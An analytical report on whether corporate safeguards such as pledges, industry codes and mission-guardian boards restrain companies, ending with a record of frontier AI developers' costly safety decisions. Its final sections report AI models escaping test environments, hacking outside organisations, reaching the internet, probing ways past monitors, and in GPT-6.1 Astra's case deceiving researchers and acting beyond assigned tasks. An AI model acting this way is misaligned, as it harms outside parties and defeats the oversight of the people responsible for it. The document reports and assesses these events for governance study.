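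*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compares 141 listed signatories with other companies, weighted so that the two groups have a similar mix of sizes and industries. It uses a database of penalties above $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies. Workplace-safety violations are the most common kind in the database, so this is one of the few studies of a corporate promise that measure something close to safety.

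The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than their peers and paid more in penalties. Their carbon emissions were no lower and sometimes higher. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no improvement relative to other companies after signing, which counts against the possibility that companies signed because they wanted to improve. But they could follow the signatories for only a year or two, and the pandemic disrupted both work and inspections in 2020, so the evidence on the effects of signing is weaker than the evidence on which companies signed. Signatories could also look worse than they are if inspectors visit famous companies more often.

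Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They argue that signing the pledge is riskier for an executive who doesn't mean it, because he is more likely to be caught breaking his word and shamed for it, so investors should be able to learn something about him from his decision to sign. They found that signatories were slightly more likely than other listed companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher scores from Refinitiv, a firm that rates companies on social and environmental conduct, and their scores for the treatment of employees and communities kept rising.

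Raghunandan and Rajgopal found the same high scores, so the two studies mainly disagree about what the scores mean. They had earlier found that such ratings rise when a company discloses more about itself, but don't correlate with its violations or emissions. For safety, violations are the better measure. Leaving Russia was costly for some companies, but customers and governments were watching closely, and the difference was slight.

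Rajgopal told Columbia Business School that until someone can enforce such pledges, customers are the best remaining check, citing the boycotts of Nike over child labour. Boycotts can work for harms that customers find out about, but if a laboratory quietly skips a safety test, there is nobody to enforce its pledge.

### Responsible Care

An industry code goes further than a pledge because it sets out what members should do, and members have some reason to care whether the others do it. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

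The code listed more than 100 management practices, such as plans for reducing waste, but set no target for how much waste a company had to eliminate. Each company assessed its own progress every year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members who ignored the code, but it expelled nobody in the first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They then compared each plant's emissions with the normal level for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

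Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members, perhaps because the biggest polluters had the most to gain from the code's reputation. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because few companies joined or left during the period. They therefore advise caution about claiming that the code made members worse, though they found no sign that it helped.

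In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the code's effect from the effect of which companies choose to join. Suppose a chemical company joins because regulators in New Jersey are forcing it to clean up a plant there. Its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so pollution at that plant is a fairer test of the code. The study applied this idea to plants observed from 1988 to 2001. In its final estimate, from 2013, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, cancelling out about four years of the industry's normal progress.

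The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they eventually estimated that joining the code reduced accidents by about three a year per 100 plants, or 69%. That is a surprisingly large effect for a code without inspections. The estimate depends on the assumption that regulators' pressure on a company over pollution affects its accidents only by making it join the code, but a company under that pressure might well also make repairs that prevent accidents, such as fixing its valves.

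If both results are right, the difference probably depends on who bears the harm, as in the studies of private equity. An explosion costs the company itself money and reminds the public of Bhopal, while ordinary emissions spread beyond the plant and rarely make the news. The code may therefore have helped companies do what was already in their interest.

The code also seems to have protected members from the effects of each other's accidents, which is what the industry wanted most. After Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company did more damage to other chemical companies than before. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that this spillover shrank once the code existed. Members gained this protection whether or not their own plants were any cleaner.

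From 2005 the association required members to have an outside body certify their compliance. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. The study could have missed a small benefit, but outside certification alone does not seem to have made the programme much more effective.

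### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities set up a much tougher scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. All of them joined. Like the chemical companies, they knew that an accident at one plant would hurt the whole industry. The table compares the two schemes.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
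|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Teams of specialists, some from rival utilities, visit each plant about every two years |
| Peer pressure | Meetings, advice and offers of help | Chief executives learn at a private meeting how each other's plants scored |
| Insurance | Not part of the scheme | The utilities' mutual insurer requires membership and considers the scores when it sets premiums |
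| Regulator | No agency enforced the code | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant |

Insurance gives nuclear utilities a direct reason to care about each other's safety. A mutual insurer belongs to its customers, so careful members help pay for a careless member's losses. Federal law also requires every operator in the country to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $100 million per reactor.

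The regulator may matter even more. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report on its management, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was shut and earning nothing. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

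Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. But all the operators joined at about the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO has missed serious dangers too, including the acid damage at Davis-Besse.

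A few frontier AI developers could copy INPO's inspections more easily than hundreds of chemical companies could, but it would be harder to copy the conditions INPO worked under. Utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies at regulated prices, so a utility could share a safety lesson or shut down for repairs without losing customers to a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no agency can routinely close one for failing a peer inspection. Without an agency that has that power, a voluntary agreement between developers would look more like Responsible Care.

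### How far a safeguard should move an estimate

A safeguard that is easy to adopt, like a founder's promise, is weak evidence that a company puts safety first, because companies that don't can easily adopt it too. If 80% of the companies that put safety first become public benefit corporations, and 60% of the rest do too, the status raises the estimated chance that a company puts safety first from 20% to only 25%. A more demanding step, such as giving outside inspectors the power to delay releases, should raise the estimate further. If careless companies are keener to adopt a safeguard, as the dirtier chemical companies were, adopting it should lower the estimate.

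How much a safeguard restrains a company later depends on what it would cost the company to break it or abandon it. A company that cares only about money will keep to the safeguard as long as the gain from an unsafe choice is smaller than the lower of these two costs. Suppose breaking a code brings a $300 million penalty, with a one in three chance of being caught, so the expected cost is $100 million. If the company can leave the code and lose only $10 million from bad publicity, the code restrains it only when the unsafe choice would gain it less than $10 million, and a larger penalty would not change that.

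| Safeguard | Cost to adopt | Cost to break | Cost to abandon | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Almost none | Some bad publicity | Almost none | None |
| Code that members assess themselves | Fees and paperwork | Almost none | Loss of membership | None, or slightly down |
| Public benefit corporation | Legal fees | Low, if the board documents its reasons | A majority vote | Up by a few points at most |
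| Public benefit corporation whose charter lets an independent holder veto an exit | Some loss of control | Low, if the board documents its reasons | High | Up slightly more |
| Code with outside inspection, linked insurance and a regulator | High | High | High | Up substantially |

An assessor who has already counted a company's pledge, industry code membership or benefit-corporation status should give the other two very little extra weight. All three are easy to adopt, and a careless company that wants to look responsible can sign the pledge, join the code and file for the legal status in the same week.

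## Boards that can overrule investors: Ben and Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic

Pledges and benefit-corporation status do little unless someone inside the company has the power to enforce them and wants to use it. Mission guardians have the power, because they can overrule investors, but they may not want to use it. The three companies where Fried and Reiter found mission guardians, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, are the closest comparison for a new AI developer with a safety mission. At two of the three, guardians and investors have fought publicly, so we can see which powers mattered in a dispute.

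### Too little or too much

People usually worry that guardians will do too little. A guardian who blocks a profitable product faces investors who may refuse to put in more money, a founder who may leave, and employees whose shares would lose value. The public she is protecting did not elect her and can't reward her for the decision.

Fried and Reiter add the opposite danger, that a guardian may act rashly with other people's money and set back her own cause. A company can tie its chief executive's pay to the share price, but no comparable number measures "benefit to humanity", so nobody can pay a guardian for advancing the mission or dismiss her for damaging it. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when investors lose money and the guardians also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Harm to investors alone doesn't count as failure, because guardians are there to give up profit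 when the mission requires it.

Guardians who overreach are much easier to spot than timid ones. Guardians who quietly approve every risky product leave investors content and give reporters nothing to write about, so a list of public crises will miss them.

Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he doesn't name the dispute or the side that hired him. The paper's facts come mostly from court filings, company documents and news reports, and they deserve more trust than its conclusions.

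The companies differ in who appoints the guardians, who can remove them, what they can block, and who controls the money and the staff.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started their ice-cream company in Vermont in 1978 and gave it a reputation for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever accepted an 11-seat board on which nine independent directors chose their own successors. Only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

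These directors were responsible for the company's social mission and the "essential integrity" of its brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the name in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of nearly everything else and appointed the chief executive, who ran the budget and the staff. The directors could therefore forbid certain things but had to rely on Unilever's people to carry out their decisions.

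For two decades, Ben and Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disputes private. In a lawsuit it filed in 2022, the board claims that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because the closure would have devastated the local economy. If this is true, the board did what the founders wanted and got Unilever to give up some profit. We might never have heard about it if the two sides had stayed on good terms.

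The board and Unilever broke publicly over Israel. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory that Israel captured in 1967. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling ice cream in that territory was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board objected to that promise. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law doesn't let a company sell in one place and refuse to sell in another, so leaving the territory would have meant leaving Israel altogether.

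The directors had tried to end the sales, but Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream, under its Hebrew and Arabic names, throughout Israel and the territory.

The mission part of the double-trouble charge therefore looks strong, though the directors have a defence. They refused to let the company take part in something they thought wrong, and Unilever, not the board, sold the rights. They also won a settlement in December 2022 that included $5 million for human rights groups and a commitment to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. But Unilever then refused to pay the groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, had picked, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable.

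The harm to investors is harder to measure. The boycott clearly caused Unilever serious trouble. Its shares lost almost $10 billion in value in July 2021, but nobody can say how much of that was due to the boycott, because the company had also just published disappointing results, with rising commodity costs. At least six US states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than a thousandth of the company's value. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, after a failed takeover bid for part of the drug maker GSK had also angered shareholders.

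The founding documents described a nonpartisan mission concerned mainly with farming, the environment and charity. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors stretched it to cover a foreign conflict. If that is right, investors in an AI company have a similar reason to worry, because guardians nobody can dismiss may decide for themselves what "safety" or "benefit" includes.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. That disqualified Mittal and two others, and the rest resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct, leaving only the parent's two appointees. For 25 years people had assumed that only the independent directors could remove one of their own, but the parent forced them all out within weeks by changing the rules.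 The former directors challenged the changes in court early in 2026.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had far more power on paper. From 2019, the directors of its nonprofit parent chose their own successors and fully controlled the subsidiary that did the work. Microsoft held 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but it could not elect or remove any director. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". It also capped their returns, though Microsoft's cap could be as high as 100 times its investment.

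On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed him from the board. They told Microsoft only minutes beforehand. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest. When a senior manager objected that the directors couldn't have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission.

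Microsoft soon offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to take the offer unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Two days later the board announced his reinstatement. Adam D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no investor could outvote it. It lost because it could not run the company without the staff, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

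### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with a large stake in a company's future profits "superstakeholders". OpenAI and Anthropic designed their boards to resist shareholders because they saw shareholders as the main threat to the mission. But both companies also gave shares to people they could not easily replace. An AI developer needs a small number of highly skilled researchers and enormous computing power, so those researchers and the suppliers of computing power can stop the company's work without casting a vote.

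Suppose an engineer at OpenAI in November 2023 held shares worth $2 million and thought the company had a 50% chance of collapsing if the board won. She would then expect to lose $1 million from a board victory. Signing a letter in support of Altman would carry little risk, because Microsoft had a job for her. In Hart and Zingales's model, a small shareholder sells to a dirty bidder partly because her few shares won't decide the outcome. OpenAI's employees knew that together they would decide the outcome, and they still backed Altman.

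Money may not have been their main reason for signing. The board told them very little about why it had acted, and many of them admired Altman or felt pressure from colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed him, signed the letter too. But the directors would have been just as helpless if all 700 had signed out of loyalty. Employees can also use this power to support safety, if enough of them care more about it than about the value of their shares.

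Companies could reduce the pressure by paying safety staff in cash, or by buying computing power from several suppliers that own no shares in them. Both would be expensive for a young company, which usually offers shares because it has little cash.

### Whether safety was the reason

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's board was putting safety before profit when it dismissed Altman, though people often cite the dismissal as an example. In its public statement, the board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the directors and did not mention safety. Two days later the directors told staff that dismissing him was the only way to defend the mission. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve that mission. According to news reports, directors thought Altman was rushing products out, and they learned of ChatGPT's release only after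 it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the removal for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. Toner said that year that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

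These accounts can mostly be reconciled. The directors probably dismissed Altman because they didn't trust him, and safety was one of the subjects on which they felt they needed to trust him. Nobody has shown that they acted to stop a particular dangerous model. So the episode is good evidence about whether guardians can remove a popular chief executive, but weak evidence about whether they will give up revenue for safety.

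It is also uncertain whether Altman's dismissal made OpenAI less safe, as Fried and Reiter suspect. They point out that Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, later left and started rival companies. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI about three years before the dismissal, without a boardroom crisis, so some of the more cautious people might have gone anyway.

### OpenAI's new structure

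In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left its nonprofit parent with a large shareholding but no control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over the nonprofit, and after talking to them OpenAI dropped the plan to end its control. The deal that the attorneys general accepted in October 2025 removed the profit cap and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group.

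The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors, and they appoint every director of OpenAI Group. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree, but the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. Microsoft alone could probably block a removal. It owned 27% of the company at the time of the deal and the Foundation owned 26%, so if votes follow ownership, Microsoft had 27 ÷ 74, or about 36%, of the votes outside the Foundation.

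The guardians' blocking powers are unusually specific. The Foundation can veto a change to the company's purpose and certain major transactions. Its safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. OpenAI Group's directors would usually have to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but under the charter they may not consider those financial interests on safety and security questions.

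This is arguably the strongest formal safety power at any of the three companies. The guardians could use it to delay a single model without dismissing anyone or starting another fight over who runs the company. The two attorneys general can also intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission.

Critics reply that almost the same people, including Altman, sit on both boards. Of the committee's members, only the chair has to stay off OpenAI Group's board. The attorneys general may lack the staff or the political support to challenge one of the country's most valuable companies. The Foundation's directors also have a reason to want profits, because they decide how to spend its money. At its original stake, the Foundation gains $26 billion for each $100 billion rise in OpenAI's value.

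Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's current guardians to do too little in the short run. OpenAI presumably chose them because it expected them to behave differently from the old board. The guardians also know that engineers might take any abandoned project to a rival. The agreement may not last, either. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change it.

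### Anthropic's Trust before the listing

After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by lawyers who advised the company, explains that the trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors. Under the 2024 charter, they would eventually elect three out of five. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, who then elected one another for one-year terms.

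The best argument for this design is that it puts a board between the trustees and the chief executive. The trustees choose the directors, who get to know the business and owe duties to the company, and only the board can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees have no financial stake, so they don't gain from a higher share price.

The design also included what Anthropic called a failsafe and Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. A large enough majority of stockholders could change or end the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the Trust gained power. Fried and Reiter think the failsafe may be why Anthropic had avoided a crisis like OpenAI's, and Fortune reports that they consider Anthropic the better model. That may be right for investors, but the failsafe is a concern for safety because it meant that a large coalition of investors could remove the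 check just when it began to cost them money.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also notes that the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a negligent trustee, but humanity can't. Anthropic's advisers said that the company itself and groups of large stockholders could sue instead. They would have good reason to sue a trustee who wrongly cost them money, but very little reason to sue one who allowed a profitable but dangerous product. At OpenAI, the attorneys general at least have the authority to act against a board that does too little.

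One-year terms might also weaken the trustees. Research suggests that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors come to see themselves almost as owners, which is difficult in a year. By early 2025, two of Anthropic's five original trustees had left and had not been replaced.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 changed the balance of power among the trustees, founders and investors. The company now has five kinds of common stock.

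| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
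| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

On a board of seven, the Trust would choose at least four directors and the founders would choose the rest through their share. The seventh director matters most because, without that seat, the board would be split three to three and the Trust's directors could not outvote the founders' choices.

Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct a majority of the general vote.

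The Trust still can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to persuade its directors to do it, or replace them with directors who would. The powers Anthropic describes for the Trust also don't include a veto over model releases, which OpenAI's safety committee has. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

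The most important question is who can end the Trust's power. In thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and his staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. If thezvi is right, a similar coalition at Anthropic would only have to vote. The filing also provides for a time when the Trust's Class T stock no longer exists. The Standard reports that Anthropic wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility" and that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

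The founders' control should fade eventually. Once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to take over the board through elections. The Trust should then have much more say. But thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. They may be good at spotting a weak chief executive, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether a model is dangerous.

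### The case for and against the founders

Anthropic argues in its filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). They have stayed together for five years, and none of them controls the vote alone. They understand the technology better than most trustees or investors could. A founder who wanted to delay a model would also be much more likely to keep the staff's support than OpenAI's outside directors were in 2023.

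But the founders are superstakeholders themselves. The Class F share pays nothing, but they also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 243 million shares for each founder, including certain stock options. At the $111.50 opening price on the first day of trading, each holding was worth roughly $27 billion. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each with over $5 billion. The pledge weakens their personal motive for profit, but someone who plans to fund good causes with shares still wants those shares to be valuable.

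Founder control can also shut out investors who want more safety. Shareholder activists tried for years to use the annual meetings of Meta, which its founder Mark Zuckerberg controls, to raise concerns about children. Meta pushed back, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

Suppliers and customers also have power without votes. The business partners who hold Class N stock can't vote those shares on most matters, but thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can pay that only if its sales keep growing very fast, so a guardian who wanted a long delay would have to explain how the company would still meet those commitments.

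### What the listing changed

Fried and Reiter finished their paper in May 2026, before these details were public. Their central point still holds, because Anthropic raises money from investors while others decide how much profit to give up. The company warns that its decisions may hurt the value of its shares.

Their account of the kill switch is out of date. Outside investors can't win a general vote without the founders, and on thezvi's reading, insiders now hold the power to overrule the Trust. Investors who relied on the switch to protect them from reckless trustees now depend on the founders to use it.

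Fried and Reiter also predicted that, after two fiascos, few companies would choose guardians whom investors can't dismiss. Anthropic's listing is some evidence against this. Investors bought shares that gave them very little say, apparently because they expected the company to grow. So a promising new developer may be able to protect its guardians from investors without losing much funding, at least while investors are this enthusiastic.

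On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised not to bend to business or political pressure. The promise cost the company nothing, so it has no score on the 0-to-4 rule, but outsiders can hold him to it if the company later faces a costly safety choice.

### How rare a crisis is

Ben & Jerry's went more than 20 years before its guardians and owner fought in public, so "two failures out of three" makes the record sound worse than it is. Up to November 2026, the three companies had spent about 36 years in total under guardians (25 at Ben & Jerry's, nearly 8 at OpenAI and 3 at Anthropic) and had two crises, or one every 18 years. If the risk is the same each year, the 95% interval runs from one crisis every 5 years to one every 150.

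That range is almost too wide to use, and the risk surely isn't constant. It probably rises when a company grows fast, since each decision then involves more money. A low rate of crises would also be a poor sign if it came from guardians never objecting to anything.

### Four questions for a new company

An assessor can apply the questions to a hard hypothetical case in which the company's best model is ready, a rival will release a similar one next month, and the guardians want a six-month delay that the chief executive opposes.

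1. **Who appoints the guardians?** Find out who chose the first ones, who chooses their successors and whether any of them own shares. At least one should be able to judge a technical safety report without relying on the chief executive's staff. Check for empty seats, which can weaken a board without any change to its rules.
2. **Who can remove them?** List every group that can dismiss the guardians, outvote them or amend the documents that protect them, and work out how many people would have to agree. At Ben & Jerry's the owner got rid of the guardians by changing the bylaws. If the chief executive and a few colleagues could end the guardians' power before the six months were over, the guardians can do little more than advise.
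3. **What can they block?** A power to stop one release is more useful here than a power to replace directors, which takes longer and may start a fight over the whole company. The guardians also need to hear about the release in time. OpenAI's directors could have stopped ChatGPT in 2022 if they had known it was coming.
4. **Who controls the money and the staff?** Work out how long the company could pay its bills without the new model, and who could cut off its computing power. Then ask how much of the researchers' pay is in shares and whether a rival could hire them all within a week. The guardians' legal powers will not be enough if most of the staff would rather leave than accept the delay.

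## What frontier AI developers did when safety was costly

Five American companies have been near the frontier long enough to have a record of decisions in which safety was costly: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have mission guardians. The founders of Google, Meta and xAI control the votes at their companies, and nobody can overrule them for the sake of safety.

The table lists occasions when one of the five companies gave something up for safety or was criticized for not doing so. The last column shows each occasion's rating under the 0-to-4 rule as of mid-November 2026. The table leaves out anything the companies kept secret.

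| Decision | Cost to the company | Trigger | How long | Did an earlier promise require it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google keeps its LaMDA chatbot from the public | A lead in chatbots | Worry about false or offensive answers | 2021 to March 2023 | No | 0 since release |
| Anthropic keeps its first Claude from the public | A lead in chatbots | Worry about starting a race | Mid-2022 to March 2023 | No | 0 since release |
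| OpenAI works on GPT-4's safety before release | About six months | Its own tests | Until March 2023 | No | Up to 2 |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report | None | None | About three weeks in 2025 | Yes, and Google broke it | 0 |
| xAI publishes its safety framework and its report on Grok 4 late | None | None | Three months and six weeks, in 2025 | Yes for the framework, and xAI broke it | 0 |
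| xAI limits Grok's editing of photographs | Some users | Outcry and official investigations | From January 2026 | No | 0 |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | None | Competition | Since February 2026 | It removed one | 0 |
| Anthropic refuses to lift limits for the Pentagon | A contract worth up to $200 million, and a ban | The Pentagon's demand | Since February 2026 | Yes, its usage rules | 2 |
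| Anthropic limits access to Mythos | About two months of general sales | The model's hacking ability | April to June 2026 | Not clearly | 2 |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training | Two weeks, longer for one run | Its agents hacked other companies | Summer 2026 | Partly | 0 |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and riskier training | Undisclosed | Its models broke into three organisations | Several weeks in summer 2026 | Not clearly | At most 1 |
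| OpenAI pauses frontier training again | 11 days | A model reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Not clearly | 1 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A delay of a few weeks | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Replaced on 17 November 2026 | Not clearly | 2 |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Undisclosed | Safety and security concerns | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

### Chatbots held back in 2022

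The closest thing to a fair comparison is from 2022, when three of these companies had a chatbot they could have released. Google had shown LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public, largely because managers worried that false or offensive answers would hurt a company people rely on for search. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting an AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

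OpenAI released its chatbot first, even though its directors could overrule every investor. Google had no comparable check on investors and Anthropic had not yet set up its Trust, yet both held their chatbots back for about four months after OpenAI's release, until March 2023.

OpenAI was careful at times. It says it spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, though some of that time presumably went to ordinary product work.

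The rule gives Google and Anthropic 0 from the day they released their chatbots, because the problems that had worried them remained. This is a bit harsh on Anthropic, because the race it had hoped to avoid had already started by then, so not releasing Claude could no longer prevent it.

### Pauses that followed a break-in

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might also have a "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

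Eleven days later, OpenAI announced its response. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The large run restarted on 28 August. Fortune notes that work on customer products continued throughout, so the pause was only partial.

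OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Automated systems now monitor what its models do in training and testing with tools, which OpenAI said takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on computing for the activity would pay about $200 million more to monitor it. Over a year or two, monitoring may well cost OpenAI more than the pause did. Before July, it mainly monitored the work it thought riskiest and left out some training runs in which models could use tools.

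OpenAI's earlier promises in its safety framework partly required this caution. The framework calls for stronger safeguards at the Critical level, which OpenAI later confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework when it announced the pause. To judge whether OpenAI keeps its promises, an assessor will need to compare the old and new versions.

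The August measures did not stop a research model from using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it fixed these flaws and found no way out that an agent could easily use without the monitors detecting it.

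No one outside OpenAI seems to have confirmed that it was safe to restart training. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

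At least one precaution has outlasted the pauses. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI called it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access.

The August pause scores 0 and the September pause scores 1. In August OpenAI went further than anyone had forced it to, which would earn 1 point, but it loses that point because it lifted the pause while the danger remained, as the September escape showed, even though it kept the extra monitoring in place. In September OpenAI stopped within a day or so, before outsiders knew of the escape. The small loss earns 1 point and the early action doubles it to 2, but the score is halved to 1 because the ban on internet access is less than a year old.

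On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. By the end of August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

All of these pauses came after a model had got out. Pausing then is better than carrying on, but we would learn more about a developer from how it responded to a warning sign before anything went wrong. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, and covered only part of its work.

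### The model OpenAI didn't release

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI found the problem itself and the model had not yet reached customers. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that people expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

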